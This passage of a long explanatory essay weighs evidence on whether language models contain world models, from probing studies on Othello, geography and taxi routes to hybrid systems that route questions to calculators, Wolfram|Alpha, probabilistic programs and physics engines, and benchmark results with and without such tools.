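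The choice of training games made a larger difference. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on roughly 110,000 games between people, most of whom were trying to win. The best nonlinear probe misread about six squares per board in that copy. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), other researchers replaced some of its moves with different legal ones, and it failed immediately, while the copy trained on random games continued almost perfectly. Good players avoid most legal positions, so their games omit much of the board's behaviour.

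This makes it harder to generalise from Othello to chatbots. People write mostly about situations that interest them, so ordinary text is more like the championship games than the random ones. Yildirim and Paul add that Othello has a small set of squares and states that a researcher can list in advance, and that the network saw a very dense sample of its games. They doubt that most of what people write about can be divided up this way.

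### Places and dates in ordinary language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether models trained on ordinary text represent locations and dates internally. They gave Meta's Llama 2 models tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures and works of art, as well as news headlines, then trained linear probes to predict a latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activations. With the largest model, the probes explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the positions of places around the world and about 84 per cent of the variation in historical figures' years of death. The probes did much worse on places within New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activation tracked location or time.

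A linear probe that explains 91 per cent of the variance still has a typical error of 30 per cent of the standard deviation, since √0.09 = 0.3. If the latitudes of the places had a standard deviation of 25°, the typical error would be 7.5°, or about 500 miles. That is accurate enough to tell Japan from Australia, but not to give the distance from Chicago to Tokyo to within a few miles, as coordinates in a knowledge base do. The network may contain more exact positions that a linear probe can't read.

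This experiment is the basis for Li and colleagues' warning that word counts may already contain such a map. For example, people mention Tokyo with Osaka more often than with Chicago. Li and colleagues note that GloVe, a method for turning words into vectors, gave results very close to those of a simple linear compression of such counts.

The objection concerns only where the map came from. Curators typed the coordinates into Wolfram|Alpha, so it would be unfair to hold a network to a stricter standard than a knowledge system. A stronger objection is that finding a map with a probe doesn't show that the model's answers depend on the map, or that the map agrees with all its other output about the same places.

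Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied scenes rather than geography in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, giving a newer model, Llama 3.2, short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table". The descriptions used 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relations from the model's activations almost perfectly. After the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions, opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions, and "above and to the right" lay close to the sum of "above" and "right". In a late layer, the angle between such sums and the actual combined relations averaged 6°.

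In the full space of activations, the angle was about 67°, so the neat geometry accounts for only part of what the model computes when it reads these sentences. The descriptions also name the relations outright, so a much simpler program could find the word "above" and give the right label. Tehenan and colleagues report that adding a relation's direction to the model's activations could change its answers, which is better evidence that the model uses these representations. Even so, the study covers only static scenes with a few objects.

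The result for colours is weaker, even though people write about them constantly. Yildirim and Paul describe an experiment that compared distances between colours in early language models with distances in human colour perception, and found a correlation of only about 0.2. They expected better models to do better, but noted that colour is a simple three-dimensional space, while most of what people describe is more complicated.

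### Good directions from a bad map

Predicting the next step correctly may take very little knowledge of the current state. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for six. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, can't make an illegal move in the first six turns.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues designed tests for this problem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, including shortest routes and random walks. Each set of directions began with the origin and destination. The networks nearly always produced a legal next turn, and could give directions between places that hadn't been paired in training.

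The tests use the fact that two taxis at the same intersection, going to the same place, can make the same turns even if they arrived by different routes. A network with a coherent map should therefore accept the same continuations after either route. The network trained on random walks did this perfectly for continuations of one turn, but its score fell to 50 per cent on longer continuations chosen to tell different intersections apart. For example, it might allow "left, then right" after one route and reject it after the other, although both taxis were at the same intersection.

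The researchers also made the networks take detours by randomly replacing some of their proposed turns with other legal ones. One network completed nearly every journey without detours, but only about two-thirds when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from a network's routes included many streets that don't exist, some of which crossed over others.

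Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, looked for the same weakness in activations. They trained small networks to find paths through random graphs and artificial street maps of 100 points, and the networks reached about 97 per cent accuracy. The researchers then compared the activations for different routes to the same place with the same goal, using a similarity scale where 1 means the activations point in the same direction. For a network that predicted only the next token, the average similarity on street maps was 0.22, compared with 0.03 for unrelated routes.

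Part of that gap may be harmless, because a network can also record the route it took to a place. But training the network to predict four steps at once raised the similarity to 0.32, so the training task seems to matter. It also created a new problem, because the network can learn streets that don't exist. If the training routes go from A through C to E and from B through D to E, a network trained to predict two steps ahead can start to connect A to D, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the predicted steps close to the network's later activations, and report that this produced more legal routes and better recovery from disturbances.

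The experiments show that a network can predict next steps almost perfectly without having a coherent map. This is a serious problem for the argument that a model must understand the world because it predicts text so well. These networks are far smaller than a 2026 chatbot and learned only routes, so the results don't show that a chatbot's knowledge of Manhattan is incoherent.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

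Vafa and colleagues also ran the experiment on simulated solar systems, in which a network predicted orbits accurately without Newton's physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they give a trained network a small amount of new information and see how it extrapolates.

According to Newton, the gravitational force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If r doubles, the force falls to a quarter. A network whose representations were organised around this law should need only a few examples of forces to predict the rest. The researchers trained the orbit network further on such examples and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its new predictions. The formula made no physical sense.

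More data of the same kind doesn't seem to be a simple fix. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred in a network about the size of GPT-2 even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and treats the reason as an open question. It compares the network to Kepler, who found the shapes of the orbits but not the force that explains them.

This matters more for some senses of "world model" than for others. A network that extends orbits accurately but has no force law resembles an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. It fails Yildirim and Paul's definition, which requires real causal structure. A hand-built program that stored only each planet's period would also fail it. Marcus's definition does not require causal structure.

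The method also has a practical use, because Vafa and colleagues found that networks whose extrapolations were closer to the true model did better when further trained on new tasks that depended on that model. A chatbot that answers questions about orbits correctly could similarly be unreliable on a question that requires knowing the forces, even though it can state Newton's law.

### Whether capable agents must have a model

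By contrast, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent capable enough at a wide range of goals must contain a transition model of its environment, meaning that someone could recover the model from the agent's choices.

The proof works by having the agent choose between pairs of goals. Suppose a robot's push moves a box 90 per cent of the time. The agent can aim for more than k of the next 100 pushes to succeed, or for at most k to succeed, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. An agent that chooses well will take "more than k" when k is 89 and "at most k" when k is 90. The point where it switches reveals that the probability is about 0.9. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole transition model. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent gets better and can handle longer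 goals.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and the agent must be able to observe the state and get from any state to any other. The agent must also achieve a nearly optimal success rate on a large set of multi-step goals. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to contain a world model.

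A language model that only continues text has no goals of this kind, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The theorem fits better when people use a language model as an agent, for example to choose moves in a game. But a chatbot sees only a description of most situations, the world doesn't have a short list of states, and current models don't come close to optimal success on everything. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a good world model in the taxi networks, because they failed after small detours.

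The theorem also leaves open the model's internal form. A large collection of rules of thumb would be enough if it produced the right choices. Marcus wants representations of particular entities, and his intuition is that functions that only predict the next state won't suffice for general intelligence. The theorem doesn't settle whether he is right. But if language models become reliable at long, varied tasks in an environment that meets the theorem's assumptions, they must contain a transition model of that environment, and it would be hard to defend the claim that they have no world model at all.

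### Illegal moves and invented facts

Marcus's own evidence comes from behaviour. The chess errors he describes are real, and some happened early in the game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3 to make an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus also beat Grok 3, a model from xAI, at tic-tac-toe in four moves after replacing the usual marks with the letters y and z. The model went on playing after he had three in a row. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that the size of the game can't explain this failure.

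These are examples rather than error rates, and the difference matters in a long game. Suppose a model makes 40 moves per game, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being legal. It will complete only about 67 per cent of its games without an illegal move. If the chance is 99.9 per cent, it will complete 96 per cent. In either case, a person looking for a failure would soon find one. Conversely, a model that always played legal moves in familiar openings might have no usable representation of the board.

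Marcus also underestimates the evidence from other networks when he treats Othello as the only solid case. Mitchell mentions similar findings in networks that learned to predict chess moves or find their way through simple mazes. These findings from specialised networks show that this kind of network can represent chess, though not that ChatGPT tracks a chessboard. Being a neural network is therefore not enough to explain ChatGPT's illegal moves.

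A model may represent the relevant facts but fail to use them. In a note to his essay, Marcus cites work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argue that language models can encode small sets of simple statements faithfully without decoding them faithfully. Marcus suspects that the encoding also breaks down as the statements become more numerous and complicated, but he offers this as an intuition. Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has no representation of the board or has one that it doesn't use.

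All the models in Marcus's essay date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them, so his examples don't show how often a 2026 model plays illegal moves. A useful test would count errors over many games that start from unusual positions, and report separately on models that write out the board as they go. Fewer illegal moves would weaken the argument from chess, but they wouldn't by themselves show how the model chose the legal ones.

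Marcus mentions a summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times* that attributed made-up books to real authors, and he argues that a system with a proper record of who wrote what would not do this. A knowledge system that found no record would return nothing. But the statistical account by Kalai and colleagues, in which training rewards guessing, explains at least some invented facts. An invented fact therefore need not mean that the network lacks other representations, just as a person who guesses the population of a town may still have a good mental map of Europe.

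Their explanation is less convincing for Harry Shearer's nationality, because thousands of articles say where he grew up. Marcus says ChatGPT may call Shearer American one day and British another, depending on details of the context. This is better evidence for his claim than a simple error would be, because a stable record shouldn't change with the wording of the question.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. Astral Codex Ten argues that what we call a person's world model is a set of messy thought patterns that approximates a tidy model when it works well. If so, an occasional contradiction doesn't prove that a system has no model, but it can show that the model isn't reliable enough for a particular use, such as looking up where someone was born.

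### What language models lack

The Othello experiments show that next-token training can produce at least some world model. Researchers could read the board from the model's internal state with a simple function, and when they changed that representation, the predicted moves changed. The evidence is less complete for models that learn from ordinary text, but the probes for places, dates and spatial relations make it implausible that these models have no world model at all.

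The weights contain no *explicit* world model, with a record for Tokyo that a programmer can open and edit. This follows from how developers build these networks and is little evidence of what they can represent. Many models also now write out intermediate steps, and one that records a chess position in text and updates it after each move has an explicit representation for as long as the text lasts. That record may still be wrong, and the next move may not depend on it.

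The evidence best supports the view that language models lack a *reliable and global* model, meaning a single set of records that all their answers on a subject draw on. Quanta Magazine compares researchers looking for such a model to the blind men in the parable who each touch one part of an elephant. The researchers find useful fragments, some of which may contradict one another, rather than a complete model. The taxi networks are a clear example, because their predictions depended on the route to an intersection when only the intersection should have mattered.

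A network's two kinds of memory also fit Marcus's definition poorly. The weights persist between conversations, but telling a chatbot that Tokyo's coordinates are wrong doesn't change them. It changes only the activations, which don't persist after the conversation. Wolfram|Alpha keeps its facts in a lasting record that a curator can correct. Developers can alter a language model's weights to change a fact, but related facts may stay as they were, as in Andreas's example of Sundar Pichai and Apple.

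So the third premise is too strong. Language models can have representations of entities that guide their answers, and these can be very good in a small enough domain. A more defensible premise is that a standalone language model has no dependable, correctable set of records across the range of subjects it talks about. The support is strongest for the claim about correction, which follows partly from how the models work. It is weaker for the claim about coherence, because most of the detailed experiments used small networks or models that developers have since replaced.

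## How language models are joined to symbolic tools

A standalone language model has no dependable set of records that people can correct, but it can send questions to a program that has one. In the simplest designs, people build the program in advance and the language model only writes requests to it. In others, the language model writes part or all of the model that the program runs.

### Requests to ready-made tools

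In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) describe an early design from the company AI21 Labs. It has a set of modules and a router, a small neural network that sends each question to the most suitable module. A module can be a calculator, a currency converter, a link to a company's database or another language model. If no module suits the question, the router sends it to a general-purpose language model.

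Karpas and colleagues write that the most striking feature of language models is that they model the world, as their training data describes it. They wanted to add tools because a language model can't contain today's exchange rates or a company's private client list, and because it does arithmetic unreliably. So someone can favour combined systems without accepting the argument's third premise.

A calculator needs exact numbers and an operation, but a question may say that somebody lost a ball instead of saying to subtract one. Karpas and colleagues trained a language model to extract the numbers and the operation. After training on single-digit sums, the system added nine-digit numbers correctly, whereas GPT-3 without a calculator got about 9 per cent of five-digit sums right. But when they trained the system on numbers written as digits and tested it on numbers written as words, it got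 16 per cent right. All the errors came from what the language model passed to the calculator.

Google's chatbot LaMDA could call a calculator, a translator and a search system. *LaMDA* (2022) explains that the software sent each request to all three and joined the results. The language model wrote a draft, then checked it. For example, if the draft gave the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the model would write a query about his age, receive the text "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35" and rewrite the sentence. The first word of each output determined whether the software sent it to the tools or to the user, so the model could make several queries before answering. Google trained the model on 40,000 turns of dialogue in which people looked up claims and corrected them.

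In another conversation, LaMDA drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró. He was active until the late 1960s, and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. The searches found no support for the claim, and the final answer mentioned her work in Japanese flower arrangement instead. But this check didn't change the model's weights, so the same false claim could appear in the next draft.

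### Learning when to call

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) used only a handful of human examples to train a model to call tools. The model reads ordinary web text and proposes calls where they might help. Software runs the calls and keeps those whose results make the following words easier to predict.

The measure is the loss, a weighted sum of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each of the next five tokens. The first token has a weight of 1/3, and the weights decrease after that. Let L⁺ be the loss when the model sees the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the loss without the result, either with the call or with no call at all, whichever is lower. The software keeps the call if

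L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers choose.

One of their examples is a sentence about 1,400 participants, of whom 400, or 29 per cent, passed a test. Suppose the model gives the token "29" a probability of 0.05 without the calculator's result and 0.60 with it, and the probabilities of later tokens stay the same. The loss then falls by ln(0.60 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 3, or about 0.83, so this call is kept at a threshold of 0.5 but not at a threshold of 1. Across the whole dataset, the lower threshold kept 3,680 examples with calculator calls and the higher one kept 994.

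The researchers then train the model further on the text with the remaining calls inserted. When the trained model writes a call, the software pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and resumes generation.

This method keeps calls whose results help predict the text, whether or not the text is true. If a web page gave the wrong population for Togo, a call that returned the correct figure would make the page's figure harder to predict, and the filter would probably discard the call.

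The result can also lose precision before it reaches the model. Toolformer's calculator rounds to two decimal places, so 400 ÷ 1,400 becomes 0.29. That is accurate enough for a percentage, but if the model later multiplied 0.29 by 1,400, it would get 406 instead of 400.

A tool call doesn't necessarily give a language model access to a knowledge system. Toolformer had five tools. Its question-answering tool was another language model with a search function, and its translator was also a neural network. Its calculator stored no facts about the world, and its calendar provided only today's date.

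### One call to Wolfram|Alpha

The plugin that connected ChatGPT to Wolfram|Alpha in March 2023 gave it access to a much larger store of facts. Wolfram (2023), in *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!*, tried it on the distance from Tokyo to Chicago, which ChatGPT had got wrong in January. The call went through these steps, and information can be lost at each one:

1. ChatGPT starts a call. Its training and a prompt from Wolfram's company both affect when it does this. In one session, it didn't call the plugin for a DNA sequence until the user typed "Use Wolfram".
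2. It writes the request, either in plain English for Wolfram|Alpha or as code in Wolfram Language. Wolfram|Alpha tolerates messy English. Code can express more complicated computations but has to be exactly right, and ChatGPT sometimes used functions that didn't exist.
3. Wolfram|Alpha interprets the request and computes the distance from its stored coordinates. It can use only what the request contains, so context that ChatGPT leaves out is lost. When Wolfram asked how big Mercury is, the first result was about the wrong Mercury, and ChatGPT had to send another request.
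4. The plugin returns the result as text, and the software adds it to ChatGPT's input.
5. ChatGPT writes the answer. It may use only part of the result and add statements of its own. Wolfram's *Q&A from April 18, 2023* (2023) warns that ChatGPT's reasoning around a result can still contain hallucinations.

Turning the result into text can also cut its connection to the knowledge base. Wolfram asked ChatGPT for the world's top beef producers and then for a map of them. ChatGPT got the figures from Wolfram|Alpha and copied them into a program that drew the map. Wolfram thought it a slight pity that the program contained the numbers instead of a query for beef production. If a curator later corrected a figure in Wolfram|Alpha, the map would still use the old one.

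In this design, the curated knowledge base represents the world and remains after the conversation ends. The tool also makes the predictions about the world. When Wolfram asked how far away Jupiter was at that moment, his software computed the distance, and ChatGPT predicted only the words around it.

However, the combined system is less stable than the knowledge base alone. ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so the same question can lead it to send a different request, or none.

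### Turning sentences into a model

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) use a language model to translate English sentences into a probabilistic program, which describes a range of possible situations and how likely each one is. A separate inference procedure then computes which situations fit the evidence.

One of their stories is about a tug-of-war tournament. Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then the two of them together. In simplified code, the story so far and a question about it might become:

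```
(condition (beats (josh) (lio)))
(condition (beats (josh) (alex)))
(condition (beats (josh) (lio alex)))
(query (strength josh))
```

The program also needs a model of how tug-of-war works. The following small version uses invented numbers. Each player has a strength of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. A team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, and the stronger side wins. Three players have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations of strengths, and each result rules some of them out:

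| Evidence so far | Combinations left | Chance that Josh's strength is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 25% |
| Josh beat Lio | 24 | 50% |
| Josh also beat Alex | 14 | 64% |
| Josh also beat Lio and Alex together | 4 | 75% |

In the four remaining combinations, Josh's strength is 3 once and 4 three times.

Then a newcomer, Gabe, beats Josh. Gabe may be stronger, or Josh may not have tried. Suppose there was a 1 in 5 chance that Josh was lazy in this match and pulled with half his strength. To keep the arithmetic short, nobody is lazy in any other match. Gabe could then have won in these ways:

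| Josh's strength | Was Josh lazy? | Gabe's possible strengths | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 4 | 1/4 × 4/5 × 1/4 = 4/80 |
| 3 | Yes | 2, 3 or 4 | 1/4 × 1/5 × 3/4 = 3/80 |
| 4 | No | None | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 or 4 | 3/4 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 6/80 |

The probabilities add up to 13/80. Josh was lazy in 9 of those 13 parts, so the chance that he was lazy rises from 20 per cent to about 69 per cent. Gabe is stronger than Josh in 5 of the 13 parts (about 38 per cent), Josh is stronger in 4 (about 31 per cent), and the two are equally strong in the other 4 (about 31 per cent). The chance that Josh's strength is 4 falls from 75 to 46 per cent, because a player that strong could lose only by being lazy.

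All these answers are consistent because they come from the same program. If a friend then mentions that Josh had a sprained wrist, one new line of code can change every answer that depends on how hard he pulled. The program meets the three conditions for a rudimentary model of the tournament while the software keeps it. The inference procedure makes the predictions using the code that the language model translates from what people say.

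Despite this consistency, a bad translation can still lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the language model read the third match as two separate matches, one against Lio and one against Alex. Those results would add nothing new, and the program would put the chance that Josh's strength is 4 at 64 per cent instead of 75 per cent, with nothing in the inference to reveal the mistake.

Inference can also be slow. Wong and colleagues used rejection sampling, which generates random situations and discards those that don't fit the evidence. In the small example, only about one situation in a hundred would fit all four matches, and even fewer would fit a longer story. They chose this method because it is simple and general, though they call it the least efficient one available.

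The paper presents its examples as illustrations of a proposal, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on ordinary conversation. In its preliminary tests without the program, language models from 2023 or earlier sometimes seemed to approximate such reasoning, but gave odd answers to more complicated variations.

Wong and colleagues criticise attaching a separate tool for each weakness of a language model, an approach they call "a menagerie of bespoke representations and tools". They think such collections will be as hard to extend as earlier hand-built systems. They would prefer one general language for describing situations, from which a program could call a physics engine or a planner when needed.

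### Running a simulation

In *Mind's Eye* (2022), Ruibo Liu and colleagues connected a physics engine to a language model. A model trained to write code turns a question into a scene for the engine to simulate, and the software adds the outcome to the main language model's prompt as text.

Suppose a user asks whether a 1-kilogram ball or a 10-kilogram ball lands first when both are dropped from 20 metres. The simulated scene needs the two masses, the height and the strength of gravity. Without air resistance, the physics engine would find that both balls land after √(2 × 20 ÷ 9.81), or about 2.02 seconds. The finding that they land together is then added to the prompt, and the language model must include it in its answer.

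Programmers wrote the engine's laws, which stay the same from one question to the next, and the language model supplies only the scene for each question. If a programmer changes gravity to the Moon's strength, the engine will give about 4.97 seconds for the same drop. The language model can't work this out from the sentence it received about the first drop, because that sentence contains only the outcome and not the law that produced it. It would have to call the engine again or use what it had learned about gravity from text.

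An engine might also help with Yildirim and Paul's question about the ball and the box. It would run the same simulation if the question said "sphere" and "cube" instead, provided the language model translated both versions into the same shapes. A language model that depended on familiar wording could still fail at that translation, before the simulation began.

### Programs that the language model writes

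In the designs so far, people write at least the general laws. Wong and colleagues also propose having a language model write new concepts, or a whole new world model, from English descriptions. That would remove much of the labour that made Cyc expensive, though someone would still have to check what the language model wrote.

WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, learns from experience as well as instructions. It acts in a simple environment, such as a box-pushing puzzle, and a language model writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do. If a prediction is wrong, the language model revises the program until it matches everything observed so far. A planner then uses the program to choose actions.

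Suppose the program's first rule for pushing a box is:

```
if next_square in walls:
    box stays where it is
else:
    box moves to next_square
```

The agent pushes one box against another and nothing moves, although the program predicted that the first box would. The language model can fix this by changing the first line to:

```
if next_square in walls or next_square in boxes:
```

The new rule applies to every box in every later puzzle. It does the same job as a STRIPS operator, but a language model wrote it instead of a person. The program is an explicit transition model that anyone can read and edit, and running it produces the predictions.

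A program can match past observations and still be wrong. Until the agent pushes one box against another, both versions of the rule fit the evidence equally well. Tang and colleagues partly address this by preferring programs in which the agent can reach its goal. If the program is too optimistic, the agent tries the plan, fails and learns from the failure. This works well in a puzzle, where a failed push does little harm and the rules don't change. Testing a program about families or economies this way is much harder.

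WorldCoder also makes it harder to separate the language model from the tool. The finished program makes predictions without the language model, but the model needed to know something about boxes and walls to write it. A good program is therefore some evidence of what the model had learned.

### Tool use in 2026

OpenAI discontinued its 2023 plugins, but tool calls have become a standard part of language models, and developers now train models to make them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta added tool use during the training that follows next-token prediction. Of the versions released in July 2024, only those with this further training could use tools, which included a search engine, a Python interpreter and Wolfram|Alpha.

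van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the software that runs a model's tool calls the harness. It also builds the prompts and keeps track of the state of the task, and it can go through many calls without a person stepping in. Information can therefore last from one step to the next in the harness even though the model's weights don't change.

Whether data lasts between calls can also depend on the version of the tool. Wolfram's *MCP Service* page describes a hosted version that accepts only single requests and a local version with persistent sessions, where a program can use data from one call in the next. If a user corrected a wrong beef figure during a local session, later maps could use the new number. With the hosted version, the language model would have to send the correction again with each request.

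In February 2026, Wolfram contrasted his approach, which computes new content on request, with systems that search existing documents. According to the company's product page, each answer comes with the Wolfram Language code that produced it, which would let a user check whether the language model's query was the right one. On the same page, the company offers training data for teaching language models to write that code.

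The table compares the designs. "Predicts" means working out an answer about the world, as opposed to choosing the next word.

| Design | Where the representation sits | Who builds it | What lasts between questions | What people or software can update | What predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator call | The calculator has none | Nobody | Only the rules of arithmetic | No facts about the world | The language model, with help on arithmetic |
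| Search call | In documents or stored facts | Their authors and editors | The documents and facts | The documents and facts | Mostly the language model |
| Wolfram\|Alpha call | In the knowledge base and algorithms | Curators and programmers | The knowledge base, and session data in some versions | Stored facts and session data | Wolfram\|Alpha |
| Probabilistic program | In the program | People or a language model write the general model, and the language model adds the evidence | The program, if the software keeps it | The evidence and the general model | The inference procedure |
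| Physics engine | In the engine's laws and a scene | Programmers write the laws, and a language model writes the scene | The laws | The laws, and the scene for each question | The engine |
| Program written from experience | In the program | A language model, using instructions and observations | The program | Any rule that makes a wrong prediction | The program |

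## Whether combined systems use the models they can consult

In most of these designs, the tool represents the world and the language model determines when to use it. A combined system can therefore have access to an excellent world model and still answer from the language model's weights. Researchers have tested for this by comparing the same language model with and without a tool, counting its tool calls, and examining its answers when the tool's output conflicts with its training.

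### GPT-4 with Wolfram|Alpha

Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested one such system soon after OpenAI introduced plug-ins. Davis was often sceptical of OpenAI's claims, while Aaronson was on leave from his university to work at the company. In *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson calls the project an "adversarial collaboration".

Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, wrote 105 original problems and worked out the answers before testing. They gave the problems to GPT-4 with the Wolfram|Alpha plug-in, then with Code Interpreter, which let GPT-4 write and run Python. Both plug-ins could do mathematics, but only Wolfram|Alpha came with a large curated knowledge base.

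The problems fell into three sets. The "arbitrary numerical" problems had made-up details, such as the gravitational force between a hollow gold ball and a hollow copper one. The "calculation-free" problems needed no arithmetic, such as one that asked what an astronaut on the Moon sees during a total lunar eclipse. The "motivated numerical" problems had answers somebody might want to know, and often used more advanced mathematics.

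| Problem set | Problems | Score with Wolfram\|Alpha | Score with Code Interpreter | Expected score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | About 0 |
| Calculation-free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | About 0 |

The curated data gave GPT-4 no clear advantage. It already had most of the physical constants it needed, and it made no calls on the eight eclipse problems or the fourteen satellite-orbit problems. Davis and Aaronson were confident that either plug-in made GPT-4 much better at such problems, but they ran few tests without a plug-in, so their scores don't measure the improvement.

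In tests, GPT-4 often had trouble putting a problem into a form that Wolfram|Alpha could use. One problem asked it to sort eleven things, including the Hundred Years' War, by starting date. That war began in 1337, a date GPT-4 can give without any plug-in, but Wolfram|Alpha returned a different conflict, the Capetian–Plantagenet rivalry of 1159 to 1259. GPT-4 kept rewording its request, got nothing it could use, and stopped after 40 calls about this one war without answering the problem.

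GPT-4 could have put the war in the right place even with the wrong start date, 1159 instead of 1337, because the next item in the correct order was the life of Joan of Arc, who was born in about 1412. In the previous problem, which asked for the same items in order of duration, GPT-4 had accepted the wrong record and still placed the war correctly.

In other problems, Wolfram|Alpha's data was fine, but GPT-4 used it poorly. In twelve problems, GPT-4 had to say whether three given cities in the Americas were in clockwise or anticlockwise order on a map. It looked up the coordinates in Wolfram|Alpha every time, then worked out the direction itself. It got 5 of the 12 right, while guessing would get 6 on average.

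The coordinates are enough to settle the question. To the nearest degree, Caracas is at 11° north and 67° west, Amarillo at 35° north and 102° west, and Quebec at 47° north and 71° west. On a flat map, Amarillo is therefore 35° west and 24° north of Caracas, and Quebec is 4° west and 36° north of it. Counting west as negative, the direction depends on the sign of

(−35 × 36) − (24 × −4) = −1,164

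A negative result means clockwise. GPT-4 answered "counterclockwise". Wolfram|Alpha could have done this calculation, but GPT-4 only asked it for the coordinates.

With Code Interpreter available, GPT-4 didn't look anything up for these 12 problems and got 9 right. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 7 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the coordinates made things worse, but they clearly didn't help much.

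In September 2024, Davis gave the same 105 problems to OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had withdrawn the plug-ins by then. He found that the model did significantly better, though still well short of perfect, and that it often had trouble with spatial problems. The problems had been online for a year, so the model may have seen some of them in training. If it hadn't, much of GPT-4's shortfall in 2023 came from poor reasoning about the problems rather than a lack of data.

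### The same model with and without a tool

Later studies compare models with and without tools, which Davis and Aaronson did not do. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) connects language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, to a program that computes how electricity flows through a local network. Each model answered between 41.3 and 49.3 per cent of 150 questions correctly without the program, and at least 97.3 per cent with it. The program made little difference to questions about the network's layout or what was connected to it, which the models already answered fairly well. The models needed it for questions about voltages and losses, which depend on how the whole network behaves.

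Gains in mathematics are usually smaller. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) reports that access to SageMath, a mathematics program, raised every model's success rate, by 9.7 percentage points on average. The access also led the models to process 4.5 to 99 times as much text.

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 1,000 competition problems that a Python program could help solve but could not solve alone. With a code interpreter, the models' average accuracy rose from 37.8 to 43.3 per cent. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points for o4-mini and fell by 1.3 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

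The researchers also compared the written solutions that reached the correct final answer. With the interpreter, models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logical mistakes and more unsupported assumptions. They often used a program to check many cases, then treated the pattern as proven. Such a pattern can still be false. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41², which is not prime.

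The average loss in reasoning quality was small. GPT-5, the judge, chose the solution written without the interpreter in 52.4 per cent of comparisons, though for two of the seven models it more often chose the one written with the interpreter.

Tools can also make answers worse. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025), GPT-4.1 had to locate old land grants. With tools, the share of its estimates within 5 kilometres of the right place rose from 4.7 to 14.0 per cent, but its average error grew from 28.5 to 37.2 kilometres. The tools seem to have produced a few very good answers and more bad ones, which could happen if some lookups matched an old place name to the wrong modern place. The newer o4-mini improved slightly with the same kind of tools.

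The size of a gain also depends on the wording of the prompt. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) finds that tools raise accuracy where a program can answer the question, but that rewording the prompt affects comparisons between models more when tools are available. In one set-up, accuracy on questions about molecules rose and fell with how often the models called the tool. Results from a single prompt may therefore reflect how readily a model calls the tool as much as how useful the tool is.

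### Arithmetic, facts or modelling

A higher score with a tool doesn't show what the language model was missing. Suppose a model gets the distance from Chicago to Tokyo wrong. Researchers could give it a calculator in one run, the coordinates of both cities in another, and both in a third. If the calculator alone corrects the answer, the problem was arithmetic, and if the coordinates alone correct it, the problem was a missing fact. If the model still gets the distance wrong with both, the problem is probably in its modelling, because it hasn't worked out how the coordinates determine the distance.

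By this standard, GPT-4's trouble with the twelve city problems was a modelling failure, because it had the coordinates and the arithmetic was easy. The gains from a code interpreter seem to come more from better arithmetic than from better modelling, since arithmetic mistakes became less common while logical mistakes became more common.

The electricity results are harder to classify. The language models did fairly well on facts about the network, so missing facts can't explain most of the gain. But finding the voltages means solving many equations at once. A language model might set up the right equations but fail to solve them, or not know which equations to use. Either way, the program supplies a working model of the network, and the high scores show that the language models could use it on such questions.

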